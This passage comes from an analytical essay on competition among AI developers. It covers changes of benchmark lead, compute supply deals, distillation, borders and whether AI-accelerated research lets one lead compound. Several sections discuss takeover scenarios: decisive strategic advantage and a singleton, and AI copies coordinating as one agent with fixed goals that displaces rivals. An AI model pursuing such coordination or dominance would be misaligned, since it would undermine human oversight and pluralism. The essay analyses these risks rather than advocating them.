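The trade-off between ability and cost is easier to see, because a larger model needs more computing power for each answer. It creates separate niches only if buyers value ability differently. In the routing study, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.6 percentage points below Claude Opus 5, the most accurate model, at 4 per cent of the cost. Flash can therefore replace Opus 5 for most of its work unless small differences in accuracy matter a great deal to the customer.

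Buyers may also leave the cheap tier as prices fall. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the journal version of Demirer and colleagues' study, quoted by the newsletter writer asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Firms were spending their savings on better models. One company can also serve both tiers, as Google does with its cheap Flash models and more capable Pro models.

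### Seventeen changes of lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. Half of them held it for about seven weeks or less, and the longest lead among them, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

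The lead sometimes passed between models from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before losing first place to o1, so OpenAI stayed in the lead for more than six months. OpenAI models held five of the six longest leads since March 2023. Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the competition for first place has involved a much smaller group than the 59 organisations on LM Arena.

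Some changes in the lead were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, even if it is within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later Epoch AI table lists Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new data. Its estimates for both models range from about 158 to 170, so either could be better.

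### Turnover and recovery

We can use the formula from the section on web search to see what frequent changes of lead imply for survival. In that formula, $q$ compares the appeal of two products at equal size, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly size helps.

Suppose two developers start with equal shares. After each release, a coin toss decides which of them has the more attractive product, so $q$ is either 1.5 or 1/1.5. If $\gamma = 1$, nothing pulls the shares back together. With one release every seven weeks, a typical gap is about 5 to 1 after 16 releases (about two years) and about 58 to 1 after 100 releases (about 13 years). If $\gamma = 0.5$, each release also shrinks the existing gap, and a typical gap stays at about 1.6 to 1 however long the competition lasts.

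Each developer has the better product half of the time in both cases, so counting changes of lead cannot distinguish the two cases. Without recovery, turnover delays exclusion only compared with a market in which one developer always has the better product. That developer would lead by more than 600 to 1 after 16 releases. Larger swings bring exclusion closer. If each release doubles or halves the ratio, the typical gap after 16 releases is 16 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. A small developer may also run out of money long before its share reaches zero.

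Turnover can preserve several developers if each has good periods of its own and can survive the bad ones, as in the storage effect. Google can pay for years of weak models out of its search profits, whereas a company with no other business depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. Such funding can keep a developer in the market, but stable coexistence also requires that a developer with a small share gain more in its good periods than it loses in its bad ones.

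The evidence on recovery is incomplete. Two years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led Epoch AI's index, Anthropic returned to the top or within a fraction of a point of it, but this was a recovery in quality, not in market share. Menlo Ventures' estimates show Anthropic growing from a small share to a large one, as a population that passes the invasion test would, but it could also have grown because its product was better for companies' work. The catch-up coefficient of 0.48 comes only from developers that had replaced their flagship at least four times, so it leaves out any that gave up earlier.

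A better test would measure whether developers that lose share then grow faster than the market. It would be most convincing if the loss had nothing to do with the quality of their models, for instance after a long outage or a chip shortage. Such an accident would resemble the experiment in which Levine and HilleRisLambers deliberately made some wildflowers rare. If several developers, not only those with rich parent companies, regained their share while their rivals were still selling at full strength, the market would be showing stable coexistence. If lost share usually stayed lost, the market would be drifting towards fewer competitors, even with a new leader every seven weeks.

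## Chips, clouds and borders that link or separate AI developers

Several developers that compete for the same customers also supply each other. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and all four develop their own language models. Among bacteria, dependence protected a supplier only while the dependent strain could not make the substance itself or get it elsewhere. The same holds for AI developers, but a company can also choose to cut a link, so it matters what it would lose by doing so.

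### Who supplies whom

Nvidia has the largest share of the market for AI chips. Google and Broadcom design competing chips together, and AMD sells its own to several AI developers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic could therefore survive a dispute with any one of these designers. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes all four kinds of chip. TSMC sells no language models and has little reason to favour one developer over another. In a shortage, it may still favour the richest customers, because they can reserve the most capacity.

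In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of that, about four-fifths, will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

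Some of these suppliers also own part of Anthropic, their customer. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investments of up to 5 billion dollars from Microsoft and 10 billion from Nvidia, announced in November 2025 along with Anthropic's promise to spend 30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026, Amazon invested 5 billion and offered up to 20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Amazon benefits when Anthropic does well, and it reported a 12.3-billion-dollar gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

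Amazon still depends on Anthropic much less than Anthropic depends on Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least 110 billion dollars with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That averages about 11 billion a year, under 2 per cent of Amazon's total sales. SpaceXAI depends on Anthropic more than Amazon does, because Anthropic expects to pay it about 3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

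| Link | Does the supplier need the customer? | Can the customer replace the supplier? | What would cutting the link cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and the chip designers | Yes, as a group | Hardly, for several years | A great deal on both sides |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Somewhat, mostly through its shares | Partly, since Anthropic has other clouds | Anthropic would lose capacity, and Amazon would lose much of its investment |
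| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | Yes, for a large income | Partly, but spare capacity is scarce | A great deal on both sides, unless SpaceXAI finds another tenant |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, as an investor and a seller | Partly, since OpenAI also buys from Oracle and Amazon | A great deal on both sides |
| SpaceXAI and Reflection | Hardly | With difficulty | Little for SpaceXAI |

Reflection is a start-up that develops open models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that it will pay SpaceXAI 150 million dollars a month for computing power through 2029, or about 6.3 billion in all. After the first three months, though, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Reflection can't count on keeping machines it may need for years.

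### When a supplier gains by cutting off a rival

A simple calculation shows when a supplier has a reason to keep its competitor in business. Let $m$ be the supplier's yearly profit from selling to the competitor, and let $\pi$ be the competitor's own yearly profit. The supplier owns a share $s$ of the competitor, and if the competitor failed, a share $d$ of its profit would pass to the supplier's own products. Cutting it off then pays if

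$$(d-s)\,\pi > m.$$

Suppose the supplier earns 3 billion dollars a year from selling to a competitor, owns a tenth of it, and would capture three-tenths of its profit by cutting it off. If the competitor makes 10 billion in profit, the supplier would capture 3 billion but lose the 3 billion from sales and its own 1 billion share of the profit, so it keeps selling. If the competitor's profit doubles, the supplier would capture 6 billion and lose 5 billion, so cutting the competitor off becomes profitable. A successful customer is therefore in more danger than a struggling one, unless the supplier owns at least as large a share as it could capture.

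The share $d$ depends on how many other developers there are. With ten good alternatives, most of a failed developer's customers would go to somebody other than its supplier, but with one alternative, nearly all of them would go to the supplier. Dependence therefore protects developers least when only a few are left, which is when they most need protection.

A shortage of computing power also weakens the protection. If another customer would take the same machines at the same price, the supplier loses almost nothing by ending the sale, and $m$ falls to nearly zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says demand exceeds the available computing power in its market. Anthropic's long contracts presumably restore some protection, since a supplier that broke one would have to pay damages. According to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*, Anthropic nevertheless warns investors that Amazon,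 Google and Microsoft could restrict its access or raise its prices. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

### The threat to Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' language models. SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for 60 billion dollars, and SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together by then, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase made Cursor, an OpenAI customer, part of a company that competes with OpenAI.

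On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI proposed to give 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, ending access on 12 November and giving Cursor no new models before then.

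When the deadline came, OpenAI extended the access instead of ending it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's newest models under stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company gave the price or the details.

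Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses from the news site TechCrunch about the reasons for the reversal. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling its own shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just bought for 60 billion dollars. If so, the link survived because cutting it would have hurt both companies. OpenAI would also have gained few of Cursor's users, since they could have switched to another company's model in the same tool. A start-up that relied on OpenAI alone would have had much less bargaining power.

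### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Developers of open models depend on Hugging Face, a website where they publish their models and download other people's. It has more than 18 million users and holds over 3 million models. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the site for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $150 million. Nvidia is paying mostly for the site's central position. A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. He has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

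Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to let developers use any company's chips. As a chip seller, it gains from having many model developers, because it can charge high prices more easily to several competing customers than to one. Its interests conflict with those of Google and AMD, which sell other chips. Nvidia could make models tuned for its own chips easier to find or run on the site without excluding anyone. NDTV reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

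Anyone could copy the models to another site, but it would be much harder to move 18 million users who are used to looking for them in one place.

### Open weights and distillation

A developer can also help its competitors by releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, whereas OpenAI could have ended Cursor's access in 76 days. The developer can only stop releasing new weights, and the old ones then gradually fall behind newer models.

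*Distillation* gives competitors some of the same benefit without the developer's consent. A company sends many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer paid for the research and experiments that led to good answers, while the copier pays mainly for the questions. Musk testified that xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train its Grok chatbot, according to Benzinga. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

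Leading developers forbid this kind of copying in their terms of service and close accounts that look suspicious. OpenAI also hides the full reasoning that its models produce before they answer, because it would be especially useful for training. These measures can make copying slower and more expensive, but a developer can't stop it completely while selling answers to the public.

We can work out what such leaks do to the gap between a leader and a follower. Let $x$ be the gap on some index of capability. The leader improves by $g_L$ points a year, the follower improves by $g_F$ points through its own research, and leaks close the gap at rate $\kappa$. Then

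$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g_L - g_F - \kappa x, \qquad x^* = \frac{g_L-g_F}{\kappa}.$$

Suppose the leader gains 12 points a year, the follower would gain 4 without help, and $\kappa$ is 2 per year. The gap settles at 4 points, which the leader covers in four months. If the leader's defences halve $\kappa$, the gap settles at 8 points and the lag at eight months. If nothing leaks, the gap grows by 8 points every year. Leaks limit the gap because the further behind the follower is, the more it has to learn from the leader. They don't let it overtake. If the leader stopped investing, the follower would slow to 4 points a year once it had caught up.

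Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The equation predicts a short, steady lag, but the same lag would appear if the developers of open models did equally good research and started a little later. We could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the lag lengthens after leaders make copying harder. A benchmark lag also doesn't measure revenue, so a follower three months behind could still run out of money.

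### Whether leaks remove the reason to lead

The leading developer has to recover its costs before others catch up. If it earns an extra $1 billion for each month in which nobody matches its best model, and others take four months to catch up, a new model brings in an extra $4 billion and isn't worth $5 billion to train. If training costs keep rising and the lag stays the same, leading eventually becomes unprofitable. As with the bacteria in the Black Queen hypothesis, a developer will keep doing work that others benefit from only if it keeps enough of the benefit itself.

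So far, leading developers seem to keep much of the benefit of their advances. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300 per cent to 16.28 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, when open models were not far behind. Customers also pay for reliability and trust, which a competitor can't copy by training on a model's answers. However, demand was growing very fast in this period, and leaks to competitors might hurt developers more in a market that has stopped growing.

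Developers can also choose how open to make their models. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled this choice for a developer whose model is adapted by another company, the deployer, for its own product. A second developer enters later. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but it also helps the deployer adapt the second developer's model. The deployer's experience with the first model makes staying with the first developer cheaper.

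Suppose, as a made-up example, that the deployer would save 9 when adapting the newcomer's model if the first developer opened its own model completely. A year's experience with the first model would save the deployer 4 if it stayed, and the two models are otherwise equal. The first developer has three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call *Harvest*, *Defend* and *Dominate*. In Harvest, it opens its model completely, charges a high fee for a year and accepts that the deployer will leave. In Defend, it restricts openness until switching saves less than 4. In Dominate, it cuts its fee so that the deployer uses the model much more and the deployer's experience is worth 7. The developer can then open the model until switching saves nearly 7 and still keep its customer. As experience becomes more valuable, the best strategy changes from Harvest to Defend and then to Dominate.

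A law requiring full openness could backfire if the developer would otherwise choose Dominate. In the example, switching would then save 9, so the developer could no longer keep the deployer and would go back to charging a high fee. Customers could be worse off overall, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

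In this model, openness is partly a way to keep customers, so generous releases may not continue once they stop serving that purpose. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark, a 2026 model. OpenAI has released some open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, sells the computing power to run them, and Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. That figure counts uploads, and many of those models may have few users.

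Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their analysis cannot show whether leaks discourage investment. Developers in the analysis choose how much to share and what to charge, but not whether to spend billions on a better model.

### National borders

In Kerr's experiment, bacteria could coexist when they spread slowly across a plate but not when they were mixed in a shaken flask. National borders slow some kinds of movement among AI developers. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times and agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, which also requires public chatbots to pass a government review. Rules about where companies may store personal data are a weaker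 barrier, since a foreign developer can often comply by renting machines inside the country.

Ideas cross borders much more easily. Developers everywhere can read a published technique on the day it appears and download an open model within hours. In the simulations of rock-paper-scissors on a grid, coexistence collapsed when individuals moved too fast relative to the pace of competition. Similarly, a new technique reaches nearly every developer long before any of them could lose its market to a rival. The industry therefore resembles the flask in how techniques spread, though it may resemble the plate in how slowly chips and customers move.

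Slow movement also helped Kerr's strains coexist only because each strain beat one rival and lost to another, and nobody has shown that AI developers in different countries compete this way. If they don't, a closed border between the United States and China would only delay a takeover by whichever country had the better models.

Borders can do more to keep developers plural if developers are stronger at home, for instance because they know the language, satisfy local rules or have government contracts. This is niche partitioning by place. A Chinese developer that lost its foreign customers could still recover at home, because foreign competitors would be weaker there. But this protects few developers. If a border divided the world into two equal markets and one developer won each, the effective number of competitors would be 2, however many had entered.

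Chip restrictions mainly put one side at a disadvantage rather than separating markets, which changes the fitness difference between developers. Chinese developers have to do more with less computing power, but their open models still compete abroad. A government that closes its market also gains more influence over who may compete there, and could merge its own developers into one.

### Distance and the speed of light

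Some people argue that distance will eventually keep AI systems separate in a way that borders can't. No signal travels faster than light, so a civilisation spread over many stars could not wait for instructions from one centre. A reply to a question sent to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take about 8.5 years to arrive. AI systems there would have to make their own decisions, and over time they might become independent competitors.

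The argument from communication delay does not apply on Earth. Light in a glass fibre travels halfway round the world in about a tenth of a second, so a single system could coordinate machines on every continent far faster than any company can coordinate its offices. A message between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes, which is still short enough to supervise anything that takes a day.

Agents that decide separately can also make the same decisions. Argentine ants in nests kilometres apart treat each other as members of one colony without central instructions. Copies of one AI system with the same goals could similarly act as one agent by predicting what the others would do. The best objection is that copies that learn from their surroundings will change, and a copy at another star would spend years learning different things before anyone could correct it. A system could prevent this by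 forbidding its copies to change their goals, though it isn't clear that this would work over thousands of years.

Timing is the most serious problem with the argument. If one system had already displaced the others on Earth, every colony would descend from it. Distance might split its descendants into competitors in the far future, but it would not bring back the displaced systems.

### Links that ended in a merger

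Several of the companies described in this section have already merged or agreed to merge. SpaceX merged with xAI and then bought Cursor after a few months of joint training. Hugging Face rejected an investment offer from Nvidia, but Nvidia later agreed to buy the whole company. In December 2025, Nvidia also made a $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up with a competing chip, that brought Groq's chief executive and other key staff to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*.

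Except for the Groq deal, these deals mostly joined companies that did different things, such as developing models and selling a programming tool. They left fewer independent companies between the leading model developers and their users, but did not reduce the number of those developers. Xu and colleagues found that such a merger can help customers when the experience gained with a model is valuable, but can otherwise harm them because the merged company commits itself to its own model. SpaceX has not made that commitment with Grok Build, which still offers competitors' models.

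Governments can also block mergers across borders. *China shuts down Manus acquisition* reports that China stopped Meta's agreed purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents and has Chinese founders.

Large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI have not ended in mergers so far. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share that gives the company's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, however many shares other people buy. Its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists Google and Amazon among these partners, so both can profit from Anthropic without controlling it. Some investors hold shares in competing developers, as Nvidia does in Anthropic and OpenAI, and would gain less than other owners if one competitor ruined the other.

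The founders' votes would be less help if Anthropic ran short of money. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of about 103 billion dollars a year once the suppliers deliver all the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 16.8 billion, an annual rate of about 67 billion. It had nearly 132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its revenue is still growing quickly, so it may never run short. But many of its customers can leave with little notice, and it can't easily cancel these deals. If its growth stopped, its largest creditors would include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which also have the most to gain from its models and staff. They might offer to forgive the debt in exchange for the company.

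## AI that speeds up AI research and whether a lead can compound

The leading AI companies have stayed close together so far because developers can copy, supply and overtake each other. The strongest argument that this won't last is that AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. If better AI speeds up that work, a developer with a small lead improves faster than its rivals and widens its lead, until one company or state dominates the rest.

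People often call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth itself accelerate. The important question for competition is how strong the feedback is compared with how fast rivals catch up.

### From a small lead to dominance

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, when he imagined a machine intelligent enough to design better machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how this loop would affect the balance of power. He used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead, in technology and other respects, that is large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. A project that used this advantage could form a singleton.

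Bostrom argued that the outcome depends largely on how long the transition takes compared with the gap between the first project and the second. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a project that is six months ahead finishes before anyone else starts. If the transition takes decades, many projects will be in it at once. Even a long lead may not result in control, since the leader has to be able and willing to use it. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and did not use its monopoly to prevent the test.

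One developer can also come to dominate without any feedback loop, by growing faster than the others. Suppose two developers start at the same size, and one grows fourfold a year and the other threefold. After five years, they are 1,024 and 243 times their original size, so the faster one holds 81 per cent of the total. After ten years it holds 95 per cent. Real growth rates have differed by more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. Nobody can grow tenfold a year for long, and Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain that rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue.

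The feedback loop would tend to keep growth rates different. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves the algorithms while the number of chips stays the same. Such a loop needs no new factories, so it could run inside one company. It would sustain itself if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of the software. In another Forethought paper that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how fast it might go once AI could do all of the research. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

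Davidson also argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. His argument works even if the other countries never fall further behind in time, because accelerating growth turns a fixed delay into an ever larger gap in capacity. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly four months later. If the leader's capacity doubles every year, it has 1.26 times as much as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the leader has twice as much, and if it doubles every month, the leader has 16 times as much, or 94 per cent of their combined capacity.

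Others expect a more gradual change. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, many people will have built slightly worse ones, which will have sped up research everywhere. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that innovation consists of many small improvements by many organisations that trade with and learn from each other, so no single project is likely to outpace the whole economy.

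Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that one project will surprise everyone overnight, but a weaker reason to expect AI systems to stay plural. Even smooth progress can be so fast that a four-month delay leaves a project far behind. Hanson's argument bears more directly on plurality because it depends on improvements spreading between competitors.

### An equation for the lead

In the previous section's equation, leaks to followers kept the leader's advantage at a fixed size. We can add a term for the help that the lead itself gives the leader. Let $L$ be the lead, measured in months of progress at today's pace, and let it change at the rate

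$$\frac{dL}{dt} = a + bL - cL.$$

The term $a$ covers advantages that don't depend on the lead, such as more chips, more money or better managers. The term $b$ measures how much the lead speeds up the leader's research by giving it better AI to work with than its rivals have. This effect is a form of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. The term $c$ measures how quickly rivals catch up, for instance by reading papers, hiring staff, training on the leader's outputs or trying an approach because they know it has worked for others.

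Selling a model also helps rivals catch up, because they can use it for their own research. The leader's research advantage therefore comes mostly from AI that it keeps to itself.

Suppose $a$ is 3 months a year and $c$ is 0.75 a year. If $b$ is 0, the equation works as in the previous section, and the lead settles at $3/0.75 = 4$ months. If $b$ is 0.5, it settles at 12 months. If $b$ equals $c$, the lead grows by 3 months every year. If $b$ is 1.25, the lead reaches about 4 months after one year, 10 after two and 67 after five.

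When $b$ exceeds $c$, a rival may not be able to catch up even by outspending the leader. Suppose that $b$ is 1.25 and $c$ is 0.75 as before, but the rival is richer, so $a$ is −3. A leader that is 6 months ahead gains 3 months a year from its better AI and loses 3 to the rival's spending, so its lead stays the same. A longer lead keeps growing, while a shorter one shrinks until the rival overtakes the leader. The same kind of threshold lets *Gilbertiodendron* hold a patch of forest once its share is large enough.

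### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence on $b$ comes from the developers. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, including an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that, by Anthropic's measurement, Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work and worked with full autonomy in none of it. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that letting AI systems evaluate work done by AI is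 risky.

The index measures a share of the work, and even a large share can produce only a modest gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the time, making it 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work would then limit the pace, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. In its system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with a smaller speed-up.

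Anthropic's other figures are harder to interpret. It reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic calls lines of code a poor measure and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In another Anthropic study, Claude chose a better next research step than the human 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had picked the 129 cases because the human's choice left room for improvement.

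Two programming tests suggest that AI may find easy improvements very quickly but be much less useful once people have found most of them. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR used a harder starting point, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already found 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that a further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a budget of up to 10,000 dollars to improve a late, highly tuned version, and that they made only small contributions. If this pattern holds, $b$ would be large for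 a developer that starts with untidy code and would shrink as the code improves.

Outsiders have had limited success in checking Anthropic's account. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. METR had much greater access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

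OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure discussed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth the computing power, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make its research.

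### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated when the feedback would become strong enough to make AI progress accelerate without any more people or chips. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result exceeds 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first quantity is the ratio between the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, and research effort, $g_R$. Algorithms are more efficient when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The third quantity, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much more capable a model becomes when the algorithms improve. On Epoch AI's capability index, making the algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much one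 more point on the index increases effective research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

The condition holds if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is more than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. Another point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient, which takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If each point makes research at least that much more productive, each gain is enough to produce the next.

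For a rough comparison, the researchers looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If those 16 points accounted for the whole gain, each added about 9 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' time is only one input to research. But this is an average over the period, and the researchers think each point now adds more than it used to.

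The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. If that were right and nothing else changed, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's spending on agents suggests, the threshold rises. Two of the paper's authors say in their note for METR that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

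### Gains that spread between competitors

Competitors could accelerate together, so accelerating progress does not by itself make a lead compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers at once. The model uses a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease: how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to, after allowing for research getting harder. If that number is above one, the gains amplify themselves.

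Suppose two developers are equal, and each improvement leads to $s$ further improvements at the developer that made it and $t$ at its rival. Their joint progress amplifies itself if $s + t$ is greater than 1, but the gap between them grows on its own only if $s - t$ is greater than 1. If $s$ is 0.7 and $t$ is 0.4, neither developer could sustain the feedback alone, but together they accelerate and any gap between them shrinks. If $s$ is 1.2 and $t$ is 0.1, they accelerate and any gap between them grows. In the lead equation, $s$ is part of $b$, while $t$ and the growing difficulty of research are part of $c$.

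Burtsev simulated secretive and open laboratories using made-up numbers. Three secretive laboratories with strong internal feedback gradually grew further apart in ability. Three open ones, each too weak to sustain the feedback loop alone, sped up one another's progress. The open group went from broad competence to far greater ability in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive group, even though Burtsev gave the open group a fifth less research effort. Sharing may therefore keep competitors close in ability while leaving everyone less time to prepare.

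Rivals have often caught up quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, reported that it matched o1 on several math and programming tests, and published its weights and a description of how it was trained. Open models in general have trailed the best models by a few months.

However, we can infer only the difference between $c$ and $b$ from a short, steady lag. With $a$ at 3 months a year, a lag of 4 months fits $b = 0$ and $c = 0.75$, but it also fits $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1.25$. If leaders became more secretive and halved $c$, the lag would settle at 8 months in the first case and 24 in the second. If $b$ is 0.75 and $c$ is 1.5, the lag is again 4 months, but halving $c$ would make the two equal, and the lag would grow without limit. The past record therefore can't show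 how safe plurality is if the leaders change how much they share.

AI developers have reasons to share less. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It also tested Mythos Preview on training code before releasing the model. Competitors can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. But a developer that hides its best model also gives up sales revenue that it needs to pay for chips. A company with rich backers, or a government project, could hide a model for longer than a company that depends on customers.

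### What could cap the loop

Chips are the most obvious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If every new idea needs an experiment, a million AI researchers would mostly wait for machines. Algorithms have also improved faster for the largest models, at about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5 times for small ones. This may be because many improvements only work with more computing power, or because researchers expected to have more computing power and looked for improvements that need it.

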